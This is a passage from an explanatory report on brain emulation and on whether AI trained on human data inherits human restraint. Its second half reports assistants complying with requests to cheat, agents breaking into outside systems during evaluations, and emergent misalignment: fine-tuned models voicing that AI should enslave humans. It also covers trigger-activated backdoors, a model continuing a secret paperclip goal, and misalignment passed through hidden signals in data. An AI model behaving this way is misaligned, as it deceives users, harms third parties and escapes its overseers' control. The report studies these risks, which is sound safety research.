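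A good fit also doesn't show which mechanism produced the signal. Suppose a region's signal depends only on excitation minus inhibition. A model with excitation of 5 and inhibition of 3 then fits a signal of 2 exactly as well as a model with 9 and 7. If a drug halves the inhibition, the first model predicts a signal of 3.5 and the second predicts 5.5. Researchers could tell the two apart by giving the drug and scanning the person again, but a longer scan at rest would not help.

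Models of this kind can't solve a task because they have no way to take in a question or give an answer. They were also fitted to brain recordings from people at rest. *Digital Twin Brain simulation and manipulation of a functional brain network* (2026) describes recent whole-brain models as largely "descriptive simulators", and presents a more detailed model that includes activity during tasks and allows simulated interventions.

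A separate study of 228 people, some with psychiatric disorders, does connect the brain to behaviour. Tomorrow's World Today reports that researchers at Japan's National Center of Neurology and Psychiatry and Tohoku University used each person's brain connections to simulate their choices, reaction times and brain signals in several tasks. The simulations predicted choices with over 90% accuracy and matched reaction times closely. As with the twins of survey respondents, high accuracy may only mean that most people answer alike. Comparing each simulation with one that uses somebody else's connections would be more informative.

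The researchers also changed connections in the simulations to see whether processing speed or emotional reactions would improve, and found that the same change could affect two people's models differently. These results are predictions about patients, and testing them would require treatment.

### Turning a wiring diagram into a running brain

The fruit fly's brain is small enough to model in much more detail. Researchers have mapped its connectome, a wiring diagram of its neurons and the synapses between them. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) used a connectome to simulate about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses.

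Every simulated neuron follows the same simple rule. It has a voltage v, which rests at −52 millivolts and changes according to

rate of change of v = (g − (v − resting voltage)) / 20 milliseconds

where g is the input from other neurons. When a neighbour fires, g jumps by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two, upwards if the neighbour is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. The input then fades over several milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Since g fades before the voltage can catch up with it, a single synapse raises the voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts at most. It therefore takes roughly 160 excitatory synapses, all active at once, to make a resting neuron fire.

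The connectome supplies the number of synapses. Software predicts from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and this indicates whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. The value of 0.275 was the only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues took the other settings from earlier research and used the same values for every neuron, although real neurons differ.

The researchers simulated the taste of sugar by making the sugar-sensing neurons fire, and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 responded in every simulation. After the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, it responded in only 1 of 100 simulations. The behaviour therefore depended on the measured wiring, and training could not have produced it in some other way because the model was not trained.

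### What the 95% figure measures

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected this brain model to a virtual body. Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* reports the company as saying that the earlier brain model had "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". The original paper claims only "greater than 90%", but the 95% figure matches the results of one of its experiments.

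For each of 106 cell types in the brain's feeding region, Shiu and colleagues bred flies in which light activates neurons of that type. They shone the light and recorded whether any of the flies raised the largest segment of the proboscis. They then activated the same cell types in the model at 50 impulses a second and checked whether MN9 fired.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
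|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 cell types | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%. But most cell types had no effect, so always predicting no extension would have been right for 92, or 87%. It is more impressive that 10 of the 11 cell types the model predicted would cause extension did so. The model missed 4 of the 14 that caused extension.

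Shiu and colleagues could test 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% were correct, or 84% excluding the screen of 106 cell types. These are good results for a model with a single free parameter. But the predictions were mostly yes-or-no and concerned feeding and grooming circuits, and none of the tests measured how accurately a virtual fly behaves.

### How Eon's fly works

Eon's demonstration shows a fly walking towards food, stopping to clean imaginary dust from its antennae, walking on and starting to eat. The simulation runs in a loop. Events in the virtual world activate the sensory neurons, the brain model computes its response for 15 milliseconds, and a few of its output neurons set the commands for the body. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses. Eon Systems acknowledges that the 15-millisecond step may be too long for some behaviours.

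The components have very different origins:

| Component | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Connections in the brain | The connectome of a real fly |
| Behaviour of each neuron | Shiu and colleagues' simplified rule |
| Shape of the body, with 87 joints | An X-ray scan of a real fly |
| Leg movements in walking | Existing controllers, slightly modified, which their developers trained to imitate real flies |
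| Effect of the brain's output on the body | Chosen by hand, using neurons with known roles |

Two pairs of neurons, DNa01 and DNa02, steer the simulated fly. Another type sets its forward speed, and others start grooming or feeding. These are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. A real fly has over 1,000 of them, and they work in groups. Eon Systems says its approach is like predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine.

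The fly's realistic steps in the demonstration come from the trained controllers, so they provide no evidence about the brain model. The brain model determines when the fly turns, grooms or eats, but the earlier model without a body had already produced the neural signals for grooming and feeding. The fly's visual system is also running, but Eon Systems calls its activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

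Eon describes the simulation more carefully than much of the publicity does. It says that hunger, learning and hormonal changes are largely missing, and that the result doesn't prove that wiring alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour. The simulation would not count as even a minimal brain emulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' criteria, although Philip Shiu, who co-wrote that report, worked on it. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that Eon had published the code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body, which was the new part.

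### A worm's brain in a fly's body

A trained controller can hide almost any fault in the brain model behind it. Tuthill and colleagues (2026) deliberately demonstrated this in *The digital sphinx*, where they used the connectome of *C. elegans*, a legless worm with 302 neurons, to make a simulated fly walk.

The researchers fed information from the fly's body into the worm's sensory wiring. An artificial network then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The researchers trained this network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for imitating how real flies move. The fly's walk became highly realistic. Tuthill and colleagues call the model "biologically meaningless" because worms have never had legs.

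This is presumably because the trained network can work whatever the worm's neurons represent, as long as their activity varies with the state of the body. If a particular pattern of signals regularly occurs when the left front leg is raised, training can link that pattern to putting the leg down, and a different pattern would have worked as well. The knowledge of how to walk is then in the trained network, and the connectome only relays information about the body in a complicated form.

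The experiment shows that realistic walking can't establish that models built on a fly's own connectome are right, because a model that is certainly wrong also walks realistically. It doesn't show that the models built on the fly's connectome are wrong. Reviewers at the journal *eLife* judged the evidence for the experiment's basic claim solid, but asked for more extensive analyses and a better description of the methods.

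The same problem affects models whose wiring and body come from the same animal. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used a fly's whole-brain connectome as the structure of a network and trained it by reinforcement learning to move a fly's body. This network needed less training than networks with other structures. The result is useful to engineers and suggests that the wiring is suited to controlling a body. But since training determined how the network used its connections, a real fly may use them differently.

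The release of a new connectome that includes the male fly's nerve cord led to a wave of less careful demonstrations in September 2026. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examines several, including a virtual fly that plays a rhythm game. The fly's creator said it was overtrained on one piece of music and made little use of its visual input. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, which in Mineault's view makes the connectome "beside the point".

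### Interfering with the model

Researchers can test whether a model works for the right reasons by changing something inside it, making the same change in the animal and comparing the results. Shiu and colleagues did this with neurons involved in drinking. The model predicted that silencing any one of six neuron types would make flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water, and silencing five of the six had this effect in real flies. It also predicted that silencing any one of five other types would have no effect, which was correct for four of them. Both kinds of prediction are necessary, because a model in which every neuron mattered would have done about as well on the first six but been wrong about most of the other five.

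The model also made a more surprising prediction about grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78, but only the first group activated it in the model. Recordings from real flies confirmed this. The reason may be that the second group also excites three other neurons in the model that seem to inhibit the grooming neuron. Silencing those three in the model let the second group activate the grooming neuron, but as of the 2024 paper nobody had tried this in a fly.

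The model's failures were also informative. In real flies, activating a cell type called Phantom makes the proboscis extend, but in the model it has no effect. Phantom appears to inhibit another inhibitory neuron, which would reduce the inhibition on the feeding circuit. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so there is no inhibition to reduce. Another cell type, Usnea, seems to act through chemical signals the model leaves out.

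The digital sphinx would fail tests of this kind. Activating DNa02 on one side of a real fly makes it turn towards that side, but the worm has no DNa02. A model that combines a fly's connectome with a trained controller is harder to test. Silencing neurons will probably disrupt its walking whether or not the biology is right, because the controller learned to rely on their signals, so the disruption has to match the one seen in the animal. Shuffling the connections after training has the same drawback. Shuffling them first and then training the controller from scratch is more informative. If the simulated fly learns to walk just as well, the measured wiring was not responsible for its walking.

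Researchers can avoid this difficulty by using an untrained model. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 neurons of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, using the parameters published by Shiu and colleagues. Two fixed rules connected the network to a virtual body. One converted smells and approaching objects into sensory neuron activity, and the other converted the firing of leg motor neurons into steps. Twenty simulated flies, with different random inputs and starting conditions, then searched for 32 odour sources in nine walled arenas.

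| Version of the fly | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Wiring shuffled, with each neuron keeping its number of connections and their signs | 18% |
| Mushroom body (a centre for smell and learning) disabled | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| The intact fly's leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

This 95% is unrelated to the 95% in Eon's announcement. The shuffled version shows that a network with the same general statistics isn't enough, and the replay shows that the fly wasn't just following a path that happened to pass the odours. The effect of disabling the mushroom body is less surprising, because the researchers' own steering rule uses the mushroom body's output.

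Even this fly reached its targets with some of its biology wrong. Stimulating DNa02 on one side turns the simulated fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. An ordinary odour activates 68% of the neurons that encode smells in the simulated mushroom body, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. Minnick and colleagues had to weaken one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength to bring this into the natural range. With that change, they could also train the simulated fly to avoid a particular odour by weakening the synapses that dopamine would weaken in a real fly.

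Before putting the network in a body, the researchers had tested 15 pathways whose function in real flies is known, using criteria written in advance. Seven passed, but the escape reflex did not. The neuron that triggers a fly's emergency take-off supplies only 0.5% of the chemical synapses onto the motor neuron for jumping, too few to make it fire in the model. In a real fly, the two neurons also have an electrical connection, which the connectome doesn't record. When the researchers added one by hand, the signal got through. Watching the virtual fly search for food could not have revealed this fault.

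### The distance to a human brain

The largest simulation of a human brain has as many neurons as the real one. Schons describes this model, by Jianfeng Feng of Fudan University in China, which has 86 billion simple neurons. Their density and connections follow an MRI scan of Feng's own brain. The model ran on 14,012 graphics processors and took about ten hours to simulate five minutes. The team converted the model's activity into a simulated fMRI signal and found a moderate correlation with Feng's real scans. But an MRI scan can't show which neuron connects to which, so the model doesn't reproduce the connections between individual neurons in his brain.

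The data needed for an accurate human model are far out of reach. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. People have fully checked the tracing of 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Images of an entire human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, a few per cent of Schons's rough estimate of all the data storage in the world. Cost is an even bigger obstacle. Reconstructing a mouse neuron often costs about $1,000, and at that price a human brain would cost $86 trillion. At ten cents a neuron, it would cost $8.6 billion, comparable to the largest scientific projects of the past.

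Recording is harder still. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which anyone had recorded over 90% of the neurons at once. The highest figures are about 80% for larval zebrafish and 50% for *C. elegans*. Schons expects recordings of whole mouse brains to be decades away, and thinks human ones may be centuries away or impossible. He hopes researchers can instead learn to infer what a neuron does from its structure and molecules, using small pieces of brain in which they have measured all three. He calls this approach speculative and unproven.

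Schons thinks that a well-tested model of an insect-sized brain could be ready in 3 to 8 years with at least $100 million. His optimistic estimate for a mouse brain is the mid-2030s, whereas Eon Systems said in March 2026 that it planned to emulate one within two years. His optimistic estimate for a human brain is the late 2040s, assuming generous funding and no major setbacks, and his more conservative estimate is 20 to 50 years later. These dates are his personal view and don't appear in the report's summary. They depend on several methods that nobody has yet shown to work.

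The tests that exposed faults in the fly models would also be much harder to run in people. Shiu and colleagues could breed flies with light-sensitive neurons and switch one cell type on or off at a time. Nobody can do this systematically in people. Mapping every synapse also requires slicing up a dead brain, so researchers who wanted to copy a particular person would have to collect all the evidence for checking the copy before they could start to build it.

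## Do models trained on human data acquire human dispositions that matter for safety?

Nobody can yet build or check a copy of a person's brain, so the evidence on whether models inherit human restraint comes from models trained on human behaviour, mostly text. Restraint is a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including rare ones. The dispositions that matter most for safety are honesty, cooperation, aversion to causing harm, caution under risk, obedience and the wish for power. Most have established tests for people, and a language model can take the same tests in writing.

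| Disposition | Typical test | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Reporting die rolls or income when lying pays | Share of truthful reports |
| Cooperation | Economic games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Choices that help others at a cost to the player |
| Aversion to causing harm | Moral dilemmas | Support for a harmful act compared with an equally harmful failure to act |
| Caution under risk | Choices between lotteries | Preference for the safer lottery |
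| Obedience | Orders to give someone electric shocks | The strongest shock given |
| Wish for power | Open questions, such as what one would do as ruler of the world | Share of harmful answers |

The evidence is weakest for caution and the desire for power. Choices between small lotteries are weak evidence of how careful someone would be when a mistake could kill people, and the question about ruling the world comes from a study with no human participants.

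Most comparisons with a human baseline test assistants, which are models trained further to follow instructions and give answers people approve of. Base models and models fine-tuned on human choices, such as Centaur, are closer to pure imitation. But researchers have mainly tested how well those models predict people's choices, and have less often studied the choices the models produce themselves.

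### Cheating on request

In the die-roll task, participants roll a die in private and report the result, earning 1 cent for reporting a one, 2 cents for a two and so on. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that about 95% of people were honest over ten rolls when they reported the results themselves.

Next, 390 people wrote instructions for somebody else to do the task. These instructions were given to 975 other people, who had a financial incentive to comply, and to four AI assistants. Both people and assistants nearly always complied with instructions to be honest. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. In a second task, where under-reporting income took money from the Red Cross, the assistants complied with about 60% of requests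 to cheat fully. Across the two tasks, people complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests.

This large difference is in obedience more than in honesty, since the assistants reported truthfully when asked to. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people refuse because cheating is morally burdensome for them in a way it isn't for machines. But the text that assistants learned from includes many people refusing dishonest orders, so a model that only imitated people might refuse more often than these assistants did. The study didn't test base models, so it can't separate the effect of imitation from that of later training to follow instructions.

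Explicit prohibitions reduced the cheating. The most effective was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions forbidding any misreporting, which cut the odds of compliance with dishonest requests by about 99% in the die-roll task and 94% in the tax task. General reminders about fairness and integrity worked less well. GPT-4, the oldest of the four assistants, responded best to the warnings. All four date from 2023 or 2024, so current assistants may behave differently.

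### Obedience to authority

The best-known human baseline for obedience comes from Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but 65% of participants in the baseline condition went on to the maximum of 450 volts. That figure depends heavily on the set-up. According to Scientific American, Milgram described 18 variants, and almost everyone reached the maximum in a pilot where the stranger gave no feedback.

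It is also unclear how much of this was obedience. In *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, Robbins describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's new analysis of recordings from 136 sessions. Participants who kept giving shocks had stopped following other parts of the procedure, and no participant continued after the experimenter told them they had no choice. A model that gives the maximum shock in 65% of runs would match Milgram's famous result but might not behave like his participants.

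Researchers have run text versions of Milgram's obedience experiment on language models. An early replication by Aher and colleagues, using a model from the GPT-3 era, reproduced the broad human pattern. More recently, *Open source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks* suggested that models may keep giving shocks partly because they are continuing a pattern. After twenty turns in which the model has given a shock, another shock is the most natural continuation of the text, whoever is giving the orders. Psychologists have explained the human result by other mechanisms, including participants' feeling that the experimenter is responsible.

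Researchers could distinguish these explanations by starting a model at a high voltage with no record of earlier shocks. If its compliance drops sharply, the pattern of earlier shocks was causing much of the compliance. It would also be better to disguise the experiment, because the training text of any recent model surely includes accounts of the original.

### Economic games and moral dilemmas

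In economic games, an assistant's typical answer closely resembles a person's. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a study by Mei and colleagues that randomly sampled answers from models and people and checked how common each answer was among people. On average across the games, the models' answers were more common than the people's.

A model can get that result while simulating people poorly. Suppose 50% of people give away half their money, 30% give a smaller share and 20% give nothing. If each answer is scored by how common it is, a randomly chosen person scores 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%, on average. A model that always gives half scores 50%, so it seems more human than a randomly chosen person even though it never acts selfishly. Real models do vary less than people in these games. This may suit someone who wants a cooperative assistant,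 but it means the models have not copied the range of human cooperation.

Models depart more clearly from the human average on moral dilemmas. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models gave more altruistic answers than people did when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They also showed a stronger omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act as worse than an equally harmful failure to act, when both acting and doing nothing would cause harm.

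A second study with 490 people found the same omission bias, and also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when rewording the question reversed what "no" meant. For example, a model might answer "no" both to "Should she report her colleague?" and to "Should she keep quiet?", and so recommend opposite actions. People did not show this second bias. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both of the models' biases remained strong in more naturalistic dilemmas.

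It is hard to say whether these differences make models more or less safe than people overall. An assistant that favours inaction will seldom do harm by acting, but it may also fail to prevent harm. The evidence for a stronger omission bias is also limited, as *OMIT the Action* (2026) points out. It rests on 13 pairs of scenarios taken from earlier human studies and on only a few families of models. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgements. Some of what looks like a moral disposition may therefore be a reaction to the format.

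### How later training moves a model away from people

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) provides the best evidence on how assistant training affects a model's predictions of human behaviour. It compares how well 120 pairs of models, each a base model and an assistant from the same developer, predict 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. In one of these games, a seller who profits from every sale tells a buyer whether a product is good, and over 20 rounds the buyer can learn how far to trust the seller. For each decision, the researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each possible choice, then calculated how well these probabilities correlated with what people did.

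| Decisions predicted | Base model better | Assistant better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 pairs | 4 |
| Buying from a possibly dishonest seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models made better predictions than assistant-trained models in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons on games with several rounds. They still did better about five times as often when both models in a pair received identical text, so prompt format doesn't explain their lead. Asking the models to play a selfish or emotional character didn't remove the lead either. Among the largest models, however, the typical difference in correlation was 0.36 in bargaining but only 0.11 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and coordination game, so assistant training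 may not greatly distort predictions of simple cooperation.

The assistants predicted people's choices better in one-shot games and lotteries, and in the first round of the bargaining, buying and negotiating games. From the second round on, the base models predicted them better. Shapira and colleagues conclude that assistant training shifts a model's predictions from how people behave towards how they ought to behave. This makes the predictions more accurate where people follow the norm and less accurate where they bluff, retaliate or respond to how the other player has treated them.

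This explanation combines two different norms. In one-shot games, the assistants' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which raters would be unlikely to reward as fair. The assistants' advantage in one-shot games probably comes more from textbook game theory than from approval of nice behaviour.

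Assistant training often rewards answers that people rate highly while penalising departures from the original model. In theory, the best solution under such a penalty is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model gives a cheated player a 60% chance of forgiving the other player and a 40% chance of retaliating. If raters' approval gives forgiveness a reward one point higher and β is 0.5, the chance of forgiveness rises to 92%. If β is 0.25, it rises to 99%. A modest preference among raters can thus nearly eliminate a response that many people would give.

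These tests measured predictions, so they don't show how generously an assistant plays for itself. However, the altruistic answers that Cheung and colleagues found fit the same pattern. The excess rationality of digital twins may have a similar cause, since their builders mostly used assistants.

Centaur matched people more closely than its base model did on unfamiliar moral dilemmas and economic games, which suggests that fine-tuning on human choices moves a model's answers back towards people's. But Centaur's answers still differed from people's on the reworded scenarios that Schröder and colleagues used. Its training data also come from experiments that ethics committees would allow, which seldom give participants the chance to do serious harm.

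Reinforcement learning that rewards success at tasks can move a model further still. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during security evaluations. Developers train such agents by both imitation and reinforcement learning, so the incidents are weak evidence about what imitation alone would produce.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training can also change dispositions unrelated to the training task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model eight selected questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were harmful, including assertions that AI should enslave humans. The original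 GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Their control experiments help to explain it:

| Fine-tuning data | Broad misalignment? |
|---|---|
| Insecure code in reply to ordinary requests | Yes |
| Secure code | No |
| The same insecure code, when the user asked for it, for example for teaching | No |
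| Compliance with harmful requests | No, though the model then complied with more of them |
| Number sequences from a model told to be evil, without that instruction | Yes, mainly for questions in a similar format |

The insecure code was the same whether or not the user had asked for it, but the apparent intention behind it differed, so the code can't be the whole cause.

Assistant training isn't necessary for the effect. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model from the Qwen family on the insecure code, and it gave misaligned answers more often than the corresponding assistant. However, the base model answered every question with code, so they had to embed their questions in a programming task. They warn that this makes it hard to distinguish the insecure code it had learned to write from a wider change in its behaviour.

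Most datasets that produce emergent misalignment are at least partly synthetic. In one experiment, training on incorrect data written by people also caused broad misalignment, but the misalignment came with incoherent answers. It is therefore uncertain how often ordinary human records, which contain some carelessness and bad faith, would have the same effect.

### Selecting among characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose an explanation in which a base model learns to imitate many characters, real and fictional, and later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. In their account, each training example acts as evidence about what sort of character would respond that way, and the model generalises to that character's other traits.

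A little evidence could have a large effect. Suppose 98% of the characters who might be answering are well-meaning programmers, who leave a security flaw in 2% of their code, and the other 2% are saboteurs, who leave one in 80% of their code. The probability that a saboteur is answering rises from 2% to 45% after one flawed answer, and to 97% after two. But if the user has asked for flawed code, both kinds of character would supply it, so the probability stays at about 2%. This fits the experiment in which the same code had no broad effect when the user requested it.

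Training doesn't literally carry out this calculation, and the result is too extreme. By this reasoning, 6,000 flawed answers should have made GPT-4o a saboteur almost every time, yet most of its answers to the unrelated questions were not misaligned. Perhaps the flawed code could also have come from other characters, such as an incompetent or sarcastic programmer.

Other evidence for learned characters is more direct. Marks and colleagues describe a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States had 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might. Betley and colleagues cite research on the internal activity of a misaligned model, which found that training on insecure code had strengthened a "toxic persona" feature. This pattern of activity then also appeared on questions unrelated to code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and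 colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal states on a question before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This makes sense if the fine-tuning brings out something already in the model.

The account also explains why a model with human-like behaviour need not act like a typical human, since the characters include villains, invented people and machines from science fiction. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a goal familiar from stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that anything in Claude's later training encouraged this. A model can therefore learn to seek power from fiction about power-hungry machines, even if the people who wrote it had no wish for power.

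Marks, Lindsey and Olah leave open whether the underlying model could have goals of its own, apart from the character, and whether the answer will change as training methods do. Their character-based explanation could well fail under reinforcement learning on long tasks, which rewards success regardless of what sort of character would have achieved it.

### Rare harmful acts

A model could match people on all of these tests and still be dangerous, because the worst acts are rare and barely affect ordinary measures of accuracy. For example, a model might predict people perfectly except that, at every decision, it gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a disastrous act that the person never commits. This would raise its average negative log-likelihood by only 0.0001, a difference nobody would notice next to Centaur's average of 0.44 on new participants.

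Counting harmful acts directly is better, but it takes a very large number of trials. If a model commits such an act with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the rate. After 300 trials without a harmful act, the rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials.

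Those trials also have to come from the situations that matter. Betley and colleagues made models that misbehaved only when a trigger, such as a certain word, appeared in the user's message. If the trigger appears in one message out of 100,000, three million ordinary messages will contain it only about 30 times. Even if all 30 answers are harmless, the upper bound on the rate of harm when the trigger is present is 10%. Asking the same question three million times would be no better, because that tests only one situation.

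Researchers can find failures faster by searching for situations likely to cause them, but then the failure rate in the test no longer equals the rate in use. To calculate the rate in use, they would also need to know how often each kind of situation arises, which is hardest to estimate for situations that have never occurred.

The human baseline has the same problem. Collecting three million decisions from one person would take 82 years at 100 a day. Pooling many people's decisions gives an average for the group, but it can't show that any one of them is safe. Even Centaur's ten million choices are mostly about things like gambles and memory tests. Nobody has measured how often people, say, sabotage an employer when they are certain they won't be caught, so there is no human rate for a simulation to match.

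### Copying only the good traits

Even a model that copied human dispositions perfectly might not be safe, because people aren't reliably safe. In Köbis and colleagues' study, at least a quarter of people cheated when told to, and most participants in Milgram's baseline condition gave what they thought were dangerous shocks. A model could also do harm more often than a person, because it can make many more decisions. If a person does something seriously harmful in one decision out of 100,000, a model with the same disposition will do it about 100 times a day if it makes ten million decisions a day.

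This is why Mineault and colleagues would copy only selected human traits. They also reject copying one exemplary person, since even admired people have faults, and a copy in different circumstances might turn out differently. But copying selected traits is only possible if they can be separated from the rest.

Some evidence suggests that developers can sometimes teach a model a narrow skill without also giving it a bad character. Inoculation prompting, a method that Marks and colleagues describe, changes the training examples so that the user explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour. When the examples contain insecure code, the model still learns to write it but doesn't become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues cite experiments that greatly reduced misalignment by suppressing the internal activity associated with it during fine-tuning. In another experiment, at least 75% of the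 coding examples had to be insecure before broad misalignment appeared, and some later training on harmless examples reduced it.

Separating one social disposition from another is probably harder. The training that makes assistants cooperative and helpful may also make them so willing to cheat on request, since both involve doing what the user wants. Similarly, retaliation helps keep cooperation stable in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though it seems like an obvious trait to leave out. If one player always forgives, the other can betray them every round without losing anything.

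Choosing the training data carefully may not be enough either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers used a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned through training on insecure code to generate number sequences. They removed every sequence containing any of a long list of numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training a second model on the remaining sequences could still make that model misaligned. The data came from a model, not from people, so human records may not carry traits in this way. But many developers now train models on text written by other models, and reading that text would not reveal which dispositions it carries.

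## Would a much better imitation of a human be safe?

The models that misbehave in experiments are imperfect imitations of people, and many have had further training that rewarded something other than imitation. A much better imitation might show human restraint more reliably. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025, *AI Magazine*) argues that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction.

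Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would then cause or allow everyone's death. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so it will probably do neither. They think anyone who concludes otherwise must justify every step carefully, because training pushes the system towards a target that is itself safe. They don't extend this argument to reinforcement learning, which trains a system to be as competent as possible, and they consider competent long-term planners trained that way a real danger.

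The argument only concerns extinction. A perfect imitation of a swindler would still swindle people. A system that destroyed humanity would be easy to tell apart from a human, but people might not notice the difference in time. A model that behaves normally in every training situation but disastrously in a new one has no higher training error than a faithful model. The argument therefore depends on how well imitation carries over to new situations.

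### Asking the human when unsure

An imitator can handle new situations by asking for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator that does this and proves limits on how much its behaviour can differ from that of the person it copies.

The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the human, each weighted by how plausible it is. The weights add up to 1. Whenever the human acts, candidates that gave the action a high probability gain weight and the others lose it. The imitator uses only the leading candidates. A candidate qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every candidate ranked above it, where α is a small number chosen in advance.

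For each possible action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the human to act with whatever probability is left over. Suppose two candidates lead:

| Action | Candidate A | Candidate B | Imitator acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a request | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Refuse it | 29% | Just under 50% | 29% |
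| Do something disastrous | 1% | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

The last column adds up to 79%, so the imitator asks the human 21% of the time. If B is the correct model, the human also has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something disastrous when asked, so the total risk is 1.21 in a million. An imitator that averaged the two candidates would have a risk of about 1 in 200.

Under this rule, the imitator is at most twice as likely as the human to take a given action, as long as the correct model is among the leading candidates. If the human's chance of some disastrous act is at most one in a billion in every situation, the imitator's chance of committing it within a million steps is at most 0.2%.

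Disasters that develop over many ordinary-looking steps are harder to rule out, because small differences in probability multiply. Cohen and colleagues proved a bound that also covers these disasters. As an event's probability under the human approaches zero, the upper limit on its probability under the imitator also approaches zero, but extremely slowly. For a run of 1,000 steps with two possible actions, an α of 0.1, and a correct model that starts with half the total weight, the bound rules out nothing unless the event's probability under the human is below about 10^−2,100. The result proves that safe imitation is possible in principle, but the bound is far too weak to certify a real system.

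The proofs assume that one of the candidates matches the human exactly. They also assume that α is smaller than the correct model's initial weight, which the designers have to estimate. The bounds on events further assume that an action has the same effect whether the human or the imitator takes it. But the proofs don't require the world to restart, so the results apply even where a single crash would be final. The exact match is the hardest condition to meet, because a computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person, as Cohen and colleagues accept. They think it plausible that a close approximation would also be safe, but they didn't prove it.

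The human also has to stay available indefinitely. If A is the number of possible actions and w is the correct model's initial weight, then

expected sum over all steps of (probability of asking)³ ≤ (A / α³) × (24/w + 12)

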